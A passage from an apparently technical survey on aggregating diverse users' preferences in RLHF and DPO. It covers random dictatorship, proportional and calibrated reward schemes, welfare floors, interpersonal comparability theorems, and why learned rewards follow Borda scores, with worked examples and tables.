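Some researchers would go further and adapt the model to each person. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training for an average user produces answers that fully satisfy nobody. Gârbacea also argues that personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15–30% on a benchmark of personalised writing tasks. The wider evidence is less clear, and Kang (2026)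 notes in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that models without personalisation did as well as personalised ones or better in some studies.

Kang explains that personalisation depends on how varied the users are. The model in the analysis learns a set of features from everyone's data and a set of weights for each user. If users differ along every dimension that could change which answer is best, a simple algorithm's total error stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, the total keeps growing. A developer whose early users are all alike may therefore learn too little to serve different users later.

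### Giving each group its share of influence

When the model can't tell users apart, it can still let each group decide some of the answers. The purest version is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random for each question and answers as that person would like. The persistent minority that made up 45% of users and lost on all 1,000 prompts under averaging would get its favourite answer on about 450 of them.

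Random dictatorship also removes the incentive to exaggerate. What someone reports matters only if the lottery picks them, and in that case telling the truth serves them best. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the lottery to any desired accuracy, because a model that answers at random in the right proportions has the same expected effect on everyone.

However, random dictatorship ignores compromises and how strongly people feel. In the running example, it gives *a* 80% of the time and *c* 20% of the time, for expected rewards of 8.8 to type A and 0.6 to type B. Giving *a* and *b* equally often would yield 9 and 1, so both types would be better off. In the example of the joke that one user in ten finds offensive, random dictatorship tells the joke nine times in ten, for an average reward of −0.04. The plain answer averages 0.5, and a coin toss between the two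 averages 0.2.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for some preferences, this loss leaves random dictatorship with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. In the worst cases, as in the joke, a few people care a great deal and a large majority slightly prefer the opposite. Their data contained no cases this extreme, but the losses were still substantial.

| Choices about | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
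|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food deliveries | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question. A margin of 0.66 is a split of 83% to 17%, and 0.41 is roughly 70% to 30%. Random dictatorship therefore reduced average welfare most where people were most divided, which is also where a developer would most want a fair way to share influence. But when people's choices were nearly deterministic, it spread welfare more evenly than ordinary RLHF or the highest-average policy.

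Random dictatorship also cannot be carried out from the overall results of comparisons alone, because different sets of rankings can produce the same results. Suppose half of all users rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison between two answers splits 50–50. The splits would be the same if half ranked medium first, short second and long third, and the other half ranked them in reverse. Random dictatorship would never give the medium answer in the first case or the short answer in the second, because no user ranks it first.

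*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approximation that needs only those overall results. It scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to the rival it does worst against. The group of people who like a response best can be no larger than this share. The policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its score. If everyone always chooses their preferred response, the scores for responses a, b and c are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the probabilities are two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth. With only two responses, a 51% to 49% split in opinion produces the same split in the answers, whereas RLHF without a KL penalty would always give the response that the 51% prefer.

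Proportionality makes the answers less popular overall. When Kim and colleagues applied their rule to 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, every group got at least 49% of its proportional share, but the recommended film beat a randomly chosen one in only 60% of comparisons. With RLHF, the recommended film won 78% of comparisons, but some groups got none of their share. The rule worked less well on a language model with three billion parameters. When simulated groups wanted answers for different levels of expertise, the worst-represented group got 14% of its share, barely more than the 13% it got with DPO.

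A related approach represents the disagreement inside the reward model. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions and give each a weight. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 30% of annotators prefer the more cautious of two answers, the reward functions that score it higher should have 30% of the weight. The method does not require data on which annotator made which choice.

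Matching the annotators' votes could in principle take a reward function for every annotator. Halpern and colleagues prove that far fewer are enough, because the number required depends on how accurate the match must be, not on how many annotators there are. They train one reward function on the annotators' vote shares, then train each later one on what the earlier ones got wrong. On four datasets, collections of two to four reward functions matched the votes better than any single one could, with little improvement beyond about six.

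The developer then trains a separate policy for each reward function and decides how to use them. The model can show the user several answers or merge them into one, pick the policy that fits the user's stated preferences, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Calibration alone does not determine how well anyone is served. The same overall votes can also come from many different populations, so the reward functions need not match any real group of people. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree sharply with the population without losing much accuracy. This keeps out extreme views, but the developer could not distinguish them from the reasonable but very unusual preferences of a small minority.

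### Who sets the minimum

A floor protects people only if somebody sets it at a sensible level and decides who gets one. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever makes those choices. They reply that developers already distribute harm between people in standard training through their choice of annotators, and that an explicit floor at least gives critics something to contest. That is a good reason to prefer stated floors to hidden weights, but it doesn't make the developer the right judge of what is adequate. A legislature or a court could set the standard for a benefits office's chatbot, but no comparable body decides how well a chatbot must suit people with different tastes in humour.

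Any fixed floor also creates a sharp boundary, because even the smallest gain to a group just below it outweighs any loss to the average, but the group loses that priority once it is above the floor. Floors can also conflict. If two equally common types want opposite responses, one policy cannot guarantee both more than ½.

A softer rule avoids some of these problems. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a condition, called public spirit, under which a person may lose in proportion to what the population gains:

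(1 − s) × the person's loss ≤ s × the average gain,

where s is between 0 and 1. At s = 0, nobody may lose anything compared with a chosen starting point. At s = ½, a person's loss may be as large as the average gain. In the case of the one user who wants the opposite of what 999 others want, an s just above ½ would let the 999 have their way. This prevents a single person from holding everyone back, but it also means accepting that the person will be worse off than with a coin toss.

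### Separate audiences and shared answers

Serving groups separately avoids these trade-offs but has social drawbacks that none of the reward calculations include. People who each get answers suited to their existing beliefs may lose the common information that public debate requires. Gârbacea thinks language models could have this effect more strongly than recommendation systems, because they interpret information as well as select it. A model that satisfies someone's current preferences too well may also give them little reason to reconsider those preferences, and a model with information about a person's weaknesses could exploit those weaknesses. Even conditioning on groups treats a user as a typical member of each group, which serves atypical users badly.

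A single shared model can narrow public debate too. Gârbacea cites an experiment in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on a contested question. Halpern and colleagues use more than one reward function but deliberately keep the number small, partly to avoid echo chambers.

Gârbacea proposes limiting what may vary between users. Truth and safety would stay the same for everyone, while style, length, tone and technical level could depend on the user, because they mainly affect the person who reads the answer. On sensitive subjects and questions of value, Gârbacea would allow personalisation only with safeguards, such as telling users about it and letting them change it. This division is reasonable, but it gives the least guidance on moral and political questions, where people disagree most. Halpern and colleagues consider a neutral answer or a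 refusal often safer on highly contested issues than an answer that mirrors public opinion, though they add that an apparently neutral answer can still frame the question in a biased way.

Some decisions cannot be made separately for people who disagree. A donated kidney can go to only one patient, however much the public disagrees about age or waiting time. Random dictatorship could settle each case by a randomly chosen person's values, but then two patients in identical circumstances might get opposite decisions. A hospital would need one standard for all its patients, and the people who set it would still have to choose between the highest average, the smallest regret and a guaranteed minimum.

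## What must be comparable between people

Any rule that weighs one person's rewards against another's assumes that those rewards are comparable. Maximin requires comparable levels, because a developer can't identify the worst-off group without knowing whether type B with 2 points is worse off than type A with 8. Maximising average reward requires comparable units, because it weighs the points one type gains against the points another loses, regardless of who started with more. Minimax regret also requires comparable units, because it depends on which type's loss is largest.

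Developers cannot learn anything about people's levels of reward from the choices they record, and Shirali and colleagues base an argument for maximising average reward on this fact. Developers can learn something about units of reward, but only if everyone chooses with the same precision, and this condition is the argument's main weakness.

### Shifting and stretching one type's rewards

Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on the differences between rewards. Type B users would therefore choose the same way whether their rewards for responses a, b and c were 0, 2 and 3 or 5, 7 and 8. The table shows which response each rule picks under different versions of B's rewards. Type A's rewards stay at 10, 8 and 4, A still makes up 80% of users, and the model always gives the same response, with no KL penalty.

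| B's rewards for a, b, c | Average | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3 (original) | a | c | b |
| 5, 7, 8 (add 5) | a | b | b |
| 10, 12, 13 (add 10) | a | a | b |
| 0, 20, 30 (multiply by 10) | b | b | c |

Adding 5 to B's rewards makes A the worst-off type under c, with 4 points, so maximin switches to b, where the minimum is 7. Adding 10 switches it to a. The response with the highest average reward stays the same, because each addition raises the average of all three responses equally. Regret doesn't change either, since B's best possible reward rises by as much as the reward B actually gets.

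Multiplying B's original rewards by 10 changes the averages to 8.0, 10.4 and 9.2, so b has the highest average. The largest regrets become 30, 10 and 6, so c is the minimax-regret choice. Maximin changes as well, because the multiplication also changes B's reward levels.

In MaxMin-RLHF, preference comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each type's reward model. Unless the developer has some other way to set them, those constants can determine which type the algorithm treats as worst off.

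### The proof that only weighted sums survive

Shirali and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem (Proposition 3.1) about rules that score each response by some function f of the types' rewards for it. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change how well the rewards fit the data, so a well-defined rule should lead to the same optimal policy whatever constant is added to each type's rewards. They prove that f must then be affine, which means a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant.

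The proof takes four steps, with r₁ and r₂ standing for the lists of rewards for two responses.

1. If f supplies the reward for training, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( f(r(y)) / λ ). The relative probabilities of two responses depend on the difference between their scores. If the constants are not to affect the policy, they must not affect this difference, so f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = f(r₂) − f(r₁).
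2. This has to hold for every c, including c = −r₁. Substituting that gives f(r₂) − f(r₁) = f(r₂ − r₁) − f(0). The difference in score therefore depends only on the difference in rewards. Define ψ(r) = f(r) − f(0), so that f(r₂) − f(r₁) = ψ(r₂ − r₁).
3. Now raise the rewards from 0 to r, and then by a further amount Δ. The total change in score is the sum of the two changes, so ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ). Mathematicians call this Cauchy's functional equation.
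4. The equation implies that ψ(2r) = 2ψ(r), and similarly for any other whole number or fraction. It has some wildly irregular solutions, but if f is continuous, or never falls when a reward rises, the only solutions are linear. Hence f(r) = Σ_u w_u r_u + b, for some weights w_u and a constant b.

The proof also assumes that responses vary enough to produce every combination of rewards within some range, which is more plausible for a language model than for a set of three responses.

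Setting each weight equal to the type's population share gives the average reward, and the optimal policy is then

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( Σ_u p(u) r(y; u) / λ ) / Z(x).

This is the standard RLHF solution with the average reward in place of the single reward. If the reference policy gives *a*, *b* and *c* equally often and λ = 1, the best policy gives *a* 76% of the time, *b* 23% and *c* 1%. Adding 5 to B's rewards raises every average by one point. That multiplies all three terms by about 2.7, and dividing by Z(x) cancels the change.

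### How far the proof reaches

As formally stated, the proposition requires only that f rank the responses in the same order whatever the constants. This condition is weaker than requiring the same optimal policy, and rules that aren't affine can meet it. For example, the exponential of the average reward meets it because adding constants to the types' rewards multiplies every score by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

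But the policy does change. With the original rewards, the exponentials of the averages are about 2,981, 898 and 45, and a model trained with these as its scores at λ = 1 would almost always give a. Subtracting 40 from each of B's rewards leaves B's choices unchanged, but a model trained under the same rule would then give a only 53% of the time, b 27% and c 20%. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states that two reward functions that rank responses the same way lead to the same RLHF policy when there is no KL penalty, but not necessarily when there is one. The proof above is sound because it starts from the stronger requirement.

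The gap does little damage to the case for the average, since its exponential ranks responses exactly as the average does. An older theorem covers rankings directly. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, consider ways of ranking lists of people's utilities that satisfy three conditions:

- Anonymity: swapping the names attached to the utilities makes no difference.
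- Weak Pareto: if everyone's utility rises, the result is better.
- Invariance: adding a separate constant to each person's utilities does not change the ranking.

They prove that only ranking by the total meets all three conditions. For example, suppose one option gives two people utilities of 8 and 2, and another gives them 4 and 6. By anonymity, (4, 6) is as good as (6, 4). Now subtract 6 from the first person's utility and 2 from the second's in both (8, 2) and (6, 4). The results, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are equally good by anonymity, so by the invariance condition the original options are equally good too. The same method shows that any two options with equal totals are equally good, and weak Pareto then makes a higher total better. Maximin violates the invariance condition because it ranks (6, 4) above (8, 2) but is indifferent between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

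Proposition 3.1 leaves a gap in the case against maximin because it is about rules that score one response at a time, whereas MaxMin-RLHF compares the types' expected rewards under a whole policy. Blackorby and colleagues' theorem closes this gap because it applies to any lists of numbers, including expected rewards.

An affine rule can give types unequal or even negative weights. One such rule is type A's reward minus type B's. Adding a constant to either reward doesn't change how this rule ranks outcomes, but the rule would train the model to displease B. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem also leaves the weights undetermined. Anonymity and weak Pareto exclude such rules, but they are moral principles that don't follow from the data.

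Neither theorem covers minimax regret, because the regret from a response depends on how good the best available policy would have been as well as on that response's rewards. Blackorby and colleagues exclude such rules by assuming that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. Shirali and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote about the Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Like regret, this score stays the same when the constants change, and their proposition doesn't cover it because it depends on the other responses. The theorem therefore rules out maximin for a developer who has only comparisons, but it doesn't show that the average is the only rule left. A separate objection is that regret depends on which options are available, but someone who favours minimax regret may be willing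 to accept that.

### Levels, units and the classical theorems

Economists studied what information about people different rules require long before anyone trained a language model. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) showed how closely the choice between utilitarianism and leximin, which is maximin with a tie-break, depends on this information. The paper begins with three conditions that both rules satisfy: anonymity, a stronger form of the Pareto condition, and a requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on people's utilities for those options.

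If gains are comparable between people but levels are not, these conditions leave only utilitarianism. If levels are comparable but gains are not, they leave only leximin, provided two further conditions are added. These conditions, which utilitarianism also satisfies, are that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the choice, and that the rule doesn't always favour the best-off.

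The running example shows what it means to compare levels without comparing gains. If we replace every reward, for both types, with its square root, whoever was better off before is still better off, so maximin still picks c. But the change shrinks A's large rewards more than B's small ones, so maximising the average now picks b instead of a. If we square every reward instead, maximin still picks c, but minimax regret switches from b to a.

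Maximin needs more information than the average does when a policy can mix responses. It seems to need less here only because the model always gives the same response. A policy that mixes responses is a gamble, and its expected reward depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose a developer knows that A and B are equally well off when both have 2 points, and again when both have 8. Each then gains the same amount in going from 2 to 8, so a developer who can compare people's levels, as maximin requires, can also compare their gains. The average requires only comparable gains, and a developer can't work out from those who is better off.

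Rules that give moderate priority to the worse off usually need more information. According to Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, even when both levels and gains are comparable, conditions like those above leave only leximin and rules that choose the higher total whenever the totals differ. This is because such comparisons fix neither where zero lies nor how large a single point is. Fixing either one makes room for rules in between. Nash welfare, which multiplies rewards, needs a meaningful zero. If 10 is added to every reward of both types, the average still picks a and maximin still picks c, but Nash welfare moves from b to a, because B's 2 points become 12, which is no longer close to zero. Another intermediate rule scores each reward r as −e^(−r/2) and picks the response with the highest average score. It picks b with or without the extra 10 points,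 so it doesn't need a meaningful zero. But it does need points of a fixed size, because it moves to c if every reward is ten times as large.

Kevin Roberts proved several theorems of this kind in 1980 but later criticised the whole approach. Roberts (2006) argues that even when levels and differences are both comparable, the rules the approach permits must ignore a range of questions about distribution. Readers who find both maximin and the average too extreme may see this as a reason to doubt the conditions.

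Without either kind of comparison, the only rule that meets a few apparently modest conditions is dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1951 for the case where the only information is how each person ranks the options. Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds when the strength of each person's preferences is measured, if nobody can compare one person's scale with another's.

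Blackorby and Bossert give a short argument for this. B's rewards for b and c are 2 and 3. If B's scale is arbitrary, a developer may multiply these numbers by 100 and subtract 200, which turns them into 0 and 100. Similar rescaling can produce any other pair of numbers in the same order. The size of the gap therefore carries no information when a rule may use only the rewards for the two options it is ranking. The rule can use only the fact that B prefers c, so Arrow's theorem applies.

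### What licenses equal precision

Sen's theorem is directly relevant to the average, because comparisons alone don't fix the units of reward either. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the precision β multiplies the difference in reward, and the data determine only the product. If B's rewards are 0, 2 and 3 and β is 1, type B users choose c over a 95% of the time. If B's rewards are 0, 20 and 30 and β is 0.1, the probabilities for this and every other comparison are the same. The last row of the first table is therefore just as consistent with B's choices as the first row.

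Shirali and colleagues use the same formula, with the same precision, for every type. If precision could vary between types, a rule that gave the same result for every version of the rewards would have to be unaffected by stretching one type's scale as well as shifting it. No rule that gives positive weight to both A and B meets that condition. The proposition would then leave dictatorship if it required only the same ranking, as in Sen's theorem, and no useful rule if it required the same policy.

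How much this matters depends on the size of the difference in precision. In the running example, maximising the average selects a if B's true rewards are up to four times the estimates, b if they are between four and sixteen times, and c if they are higher. Minimax regret is more sensitive, selecting b only if B's true rewards are between two-thirds of the estimates and six times the estimates. A fourfold difference in precision is large. If one person picks the better of two responses 95% of the time, someone with a quarter of the precision would do so 68% of the time.

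Differences in precision can easily have causes unrelated to how much people care. Annotators who are tired, or reading in a second language, choose less consistently. A developer who assumes equal precision will conclude that these annotators have little at stake, and they will have less influence on the average. Conversely, someone who always picks the shorter answer to finish quickly will seem to dislike long answers intensely.

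A defence of equal precision goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who suggested in 1881 that the smallest difference a person can notice could serve as a common unit of welfare. Argenziano and Gilboa develop this idea in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018) and argue that people's consumer choices are enough to compare their gains. In an earlier draft, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), they derive a sum that weights each person by the inverse of their smallest noticeable difference, so someone who can detect differences half as large counts twice as much.

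The Bradley–Terry model has a close equivalent to this threshold, though not a sharp one. A person picks the higher-reward response 75% of the time when the two rewards differ by about 1.1/β. Giving everyone the same β treats a difference this noticeable as worth the same to everybody. Setting β = 1 for everyone therefore has at least some principle behind it, though it might look like a mere convenience.

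But people can notice a difference without caring much about it. A professional editor can reliably detect small improvements in a paragraph, even if they hardly affect the editor's life. A patient may be unable to tell good medical advice from bad, although the difference could be very important to the patient. Assuming equal precision would give the editor's preferences more weight. That assumption is most reasonable when people are judging the same matter of taste with similar care and skill, and least reasonable when one group knows much more about the subject than another. Harsanyi argued that nobody should assume a hidden difference between two people's capacities for satisfaction. His argument supports equal precision as a starting point, but a developer can look for differences in haste and expertise, which aren't hidden.

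The developer could instead ask people how A's gains compare with B's, but they would probably disagree, as Harsanyi's impartial observers might. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studies how to merge such conflicting judgements. If each judgement compares only levels and differences, under mild conditions the merged judgement must follow one person's. If the judgements also have a meaningful zero, they can be merged, but only by a formula of one particular form. Appointing a panel to set the common scale can therefore recreate the original problem of combining conflicting views, this time among the panel's members.

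### Putting everyone on the same range

Another approach is to choose a common scale by convention. Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, then adds the rescaled utilities across people. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that only this rule satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. Here are the rescaled rewards in the running example.

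| Response | A (80%) | B (20%) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| b | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

Shifting or stretching either type's original rewards doesn't change these numbers. The average still picks a, and maximin now picks b. Maximin and minimax regret are now the same rule, because everyone's best reward is 1. Each type's regret is therefore 1 minus the reward it gets, so the type with the lowest reward always has the largest regret. The two rules can disagree only if a developer can compare the types' rewards in ways this scale doesn't capture.

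Rescaling also removes one incentive to exaggerate, because a person who multiplies all their reported rewards by ten gains nothing. *Comparing Utilities*, a forum post on this problem, treats resistance to such exaggeration as one way to think about what makes a scale fair. People can still gain by exaggerating some of their preferences relative to the rest.

The drawback is that the result depends on which other options are available. Dhillon and Mertens drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that prevents the ranking of two options from depending on how strongly people prefer one to the other. That strength must then be measured by comparing both options with others. Suppose the model could also return an insulting response, worth −10 to A and 0 to B. A's range grows from 6 points to 20, so the differences between a, b and c shrink on A's scale. The rescaled averages become 0.80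 for a, 0.85 for b and 0.76 for c. The rule switches to b because of a response that the model would never give. A language model can return any text, so someone has to decide which terrible responses define the bottom of each person's scale.

Rescaling can also erase information about how strongly people feel, which is what made the average attractive. In the earlier example, one user in ten finds a joke offensive. With only two responses, each person's scale has one response at 0 and the other at 1, so the average reproduces the vote and the joke wins by 0.9 to 0.1. A developer can reduce this problem by rescaling once across all prompts. The difference between these two responses would then take up a large part of the offended user's scale, leaving that user with less influence on other prompts. Even so, someone who cares a great deal about how the model answers gets no more total influence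 than someone who hardly cares.

### Whether missing information settles the question

Blackorby and colleagues see it as an important advantage of utilitarianism that it needs less information than rules that add up transformed utilities, which include most versions of the priority view. An egalitarian can reply that it still matters who is badly off, even if this is hard to find out. If a clinic's scales showed only changes in weight, the clinic could not tell which patients were underweight, but it should get better scales rather than decide that being underweight doesn't matter.

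D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that critics object to utilitarianism's lack of concern for how utility is distributed, and that the condition ruling out comparisons of utility levels already builds in that lack of concern. Using the condition to argue that distribution is irrelevant therefore assumes the conclusion. They also reject the opposite argument, that leximin is preferable because it doesn't require comparing people's gains. Once a planner can compare people at all, they write, such differences in how hard the information is to obtain are illusory.

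For a developer who has only comparisons, however, the condition accurately describes the data. Applying maximin to reward models with arbitrary constants would protect whichever group happened to have the lowest numbers. The theorem is a strong argument against that practice, though not against the principle behind it. The average has a similar weakness, because it assumes equal precision. But that assumption is a plausible default in some settings, whereas the comparisons provide no basis for a default about levels.

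A developer can also apply maximin to gains, by maximising the smallest gain that any type gets over the reference policy. Constants added to a type's rewards then cancel, as they do for regret. If the reference policy gives a, b and c equally often, A starts with an average reward of 7.33 and B with 1.67. Only response b improves on both averages, so this rule picks b whatever constant the developer adds to B's rewards. The welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues measure from a coin toss avoid the problem in the same way. Both methods protect people from gaining little or losing out, but neither gives priority to a group because it was badly off at the start.

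To protect the people who are worst off, a developer needs to compare people by some fact that means the same thing for everybody. When a benefits office uses a chatbot, one such fact is whether a claimant received the payment the law provides, which shows who is worse off without anyone having to learn a reward function. Tastes in humour or prose have no obvious equivalent, but Rawls's reasons for putting the worst-off first are also weakest in those cases.

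## What standard training maximises instead of the average

Even if every type of user chooses with the same precision, so that a developer can compare their gains, RLHF and DPO do not maximise average reward. Both fit one reward function to everyone's pooled comparisons, and a response's score depends on how often people choose it over the alternative. The size of a person's gain affects the score only by changing that person's chance of choosing the response.

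### Where the averaging goes wrong

Pooled comparisons reveal an average of people's choice probabilities. With β = 1, the share of comparisons that response y wins against response z is

P(y beats z) = Σ_u p(u) σ( r(y; u) − r(z; u) ).

Maximising average reward would require a different quantity, σ( Σ_u p(u) [ r(y; u) − r(z; u) ] ), which averages the reward differences before applying the logistic function. Shirali and colleagues point out that DPO in effect treats the two quantities as equal. They generally differ because the logistic function is a curve that flattens at both ends, not a straight line.

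In the running example, response a has an average reward 4.2 points higher than c. If everyone preferred a by 4.2 points, it would win 98.5% of comparisons with c. It wins only 81%, because type B users almost never choose it. A single reward function can produce that win rate only if the gap between the two responses' rewards is 1.4 points.

Because of the flattening, a very strong preference looks much like a fairly strong one. Someone who prefers a response by 5 points already chooses it more than 99% of the time, so a preference of 500 points can raise that rate by less than one percentage point. *The Sign Estimator* gives an example in which 70% of users prefer one option by a single point and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M points. The majority's option wins at least 0.7 × 73% = 51% of comparisons however large M is. Standard training therefore chooses it even if M is 1,000,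 when that choice lowers the average reward by about 299 points. A model trained this way also tells the joke that offends one user in ten, because the joke wins 56% of comparisons.

The same paper shows that when rewards are weighted sums of features and the differences between paired responses follow a bell curve, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of people's rewards. A person's weight is the average of q(1 − q) over the comparisons, where q is the probability that the person picks the first response. For a single pair, q(1 − q) is 0.25 if the person is undecided and about 0.01 if they are 99% sure. Standard training therefore gives the least weight, per point of reward, to the people who are surest of their choices.

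### Why the learned reward follows the Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the reward function learned in RLHF ranks responses by their Borda scores, which measure how often a random person prefers each response to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation in this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009.

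The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. The developer draws the two responses in each pair independently, picking response y with probability D(y). A response paired with itself counts as a tie.

1. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing r to minimise

   L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y beats z) log σ( r(y) − r(z) ).

2. At the minimum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference to L, so the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero. That derivative is

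   D(y) Σ_z D(z) [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y beats z) ].

   Setting it to zero gives

   Σ_z D(z) P(y beats z) = Σ_z D(z) σ( r(y) − r(z) ).

The left side is the Borda score of y, and the right side is the overall win rate that the fitted reward predicts for y. The fitted reward predicts every response's overall win rate correctly, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

3. Define f(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ( t − r(z) ). This function is the same for every response and always rises with t. Since the Borda score of y equals f(r(y)), a response has a higher learned reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

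Shirali and colleagues restate the result for DPO, where the ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy, π(y) / π_ref(y), ranks responses by Borda score. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the fit converges to the Borda ranking even with infinitely many, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes.

The next table applies this to the running example, assuming the developer samples the three responses equally often. It sets the average and fitted rewards of c to zero, because only differences between rewards matter.

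| Response | Average reward | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.2 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| b | 3.0 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| c | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

Here the ranking is right, but all the gaps are too small. Responses a and b each lead c by less than half as much as they should. This matters once there is a KL penalty. With λ = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equally often, the policy from standard training gives response a 61% of the time and response c 9% of the time, compared with 76% and 1% under the policy that maximises average reward.

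Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking agrees with the average when people's deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for each response. This fails when some responses divide people much more than others. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most of its users come from high-income families, and information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, is a small nuisance to them. The information is extremely useful to the poorer minority, so including it has the higher average reward. However, responses that include it lose most comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

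They also note that if people always choose the response they prefer, a response's Borda score is the average of its percentile in each person's own ranking. This explains the result, because a favourite counts the same whether it is slightly or vastly better than everything else. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't regard this as purely a fault, because a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Capping the influence of strong feelings also limits what a group can gain by exaggerating them. But annotators could still manipulate the score by ranking a strong rival last, as voters have long known how to do in Borda elections.

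Disagreement can also come from annotators' instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases, the one trained on the harmlessness labels in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%. They then estimated a distribution of possible rewards for each response and judged the response by a value near the bottom of that distribution. This reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Judging a response by its least favourable scores resembles maximin, though the two "types" here are two sets of instructions.

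The Borda result describes an ideal case in which each response's reward can be set separately. A real reward model can't do this because it is a network whose parameters affect every score at once. Halpern and colleagues report that this restriction can make the model rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. Some developers also reduce each pair to a majority vote before fitting. That changes the rule to the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority.

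### Answers that nobody strongly wants

A response can have a high Borda score because few people object to it, even if hardly anyone would choose it first. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with an example involving three equally common types of user and summaries of three different lengths.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward | Share of comparisons won against each rival |
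|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 50.0% against long, 49.7% against medium |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% against both |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 50.0% against short, 49.7% against medium |

The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda score. Two types prefer it to the long one by one point each, and together they outweigh the type that prefers the long one by three. However, its fitted reward is only 0.013 points ahead, so with λ = 1 the trained model would give all three lengths almost equally often. At λ = 0.01 it would give the medium summary 64% of the time, and a still weaker penalty would push that towards 100%.

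Shirali and colleagues call this effect mediocrity promotion, but whether it is a mistake depends on the rule one accepts. Maximin would also choose the medium summary, because it gives everyone one point and any policy that sometimes gives another length leaves type 3 with less.

A further experiment by Shirali and colleagues gives some idea of how often the learned ranking goes wrong. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on comparisons labelled by simulated users who wanted long, short or mid-length text. The ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the true average, compared with only 67.4% for DPO. The Borda result can't explain this gap, because in theory both methods produce the same ranking.

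### How the choice of alternatives changes the answer

Unlike average reward, the Borda score depends on D, the developer's choice of which responses to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of annotator have rewards of 6, 1 and 4 and of 3, 9 and 4 for three responses. The second response has the highest average, at 5, against 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. If the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two appear equally often, DPO ranks the second response top, but if the third makes up 4%, DPO ranks the first top. The second response narrowly beats the first when annotators compare them directly, but the first does better against the third than the second does, and that advantage counts for more as the third appears more often.

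Something similar can happen in the running example. Response b beats c slightly more often than a does. If c made up 90% of the sampled responses, the learned ranking would therefore place b above a, even though a has the higher average reward and wins most direct comparisons with b.

To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues used opinion surveys from the Pew Research Center. They treated political groups as types, estimated each group's reward for every answer option, and calculated Borda scores under different ways of sampling the options. Changing the sampling could alter the ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions and the top option in 136. For half of the questions whose ranking could change, shifting less than 23 percentage points of probability between options was enough to change it (a total variation distance under 0.23).

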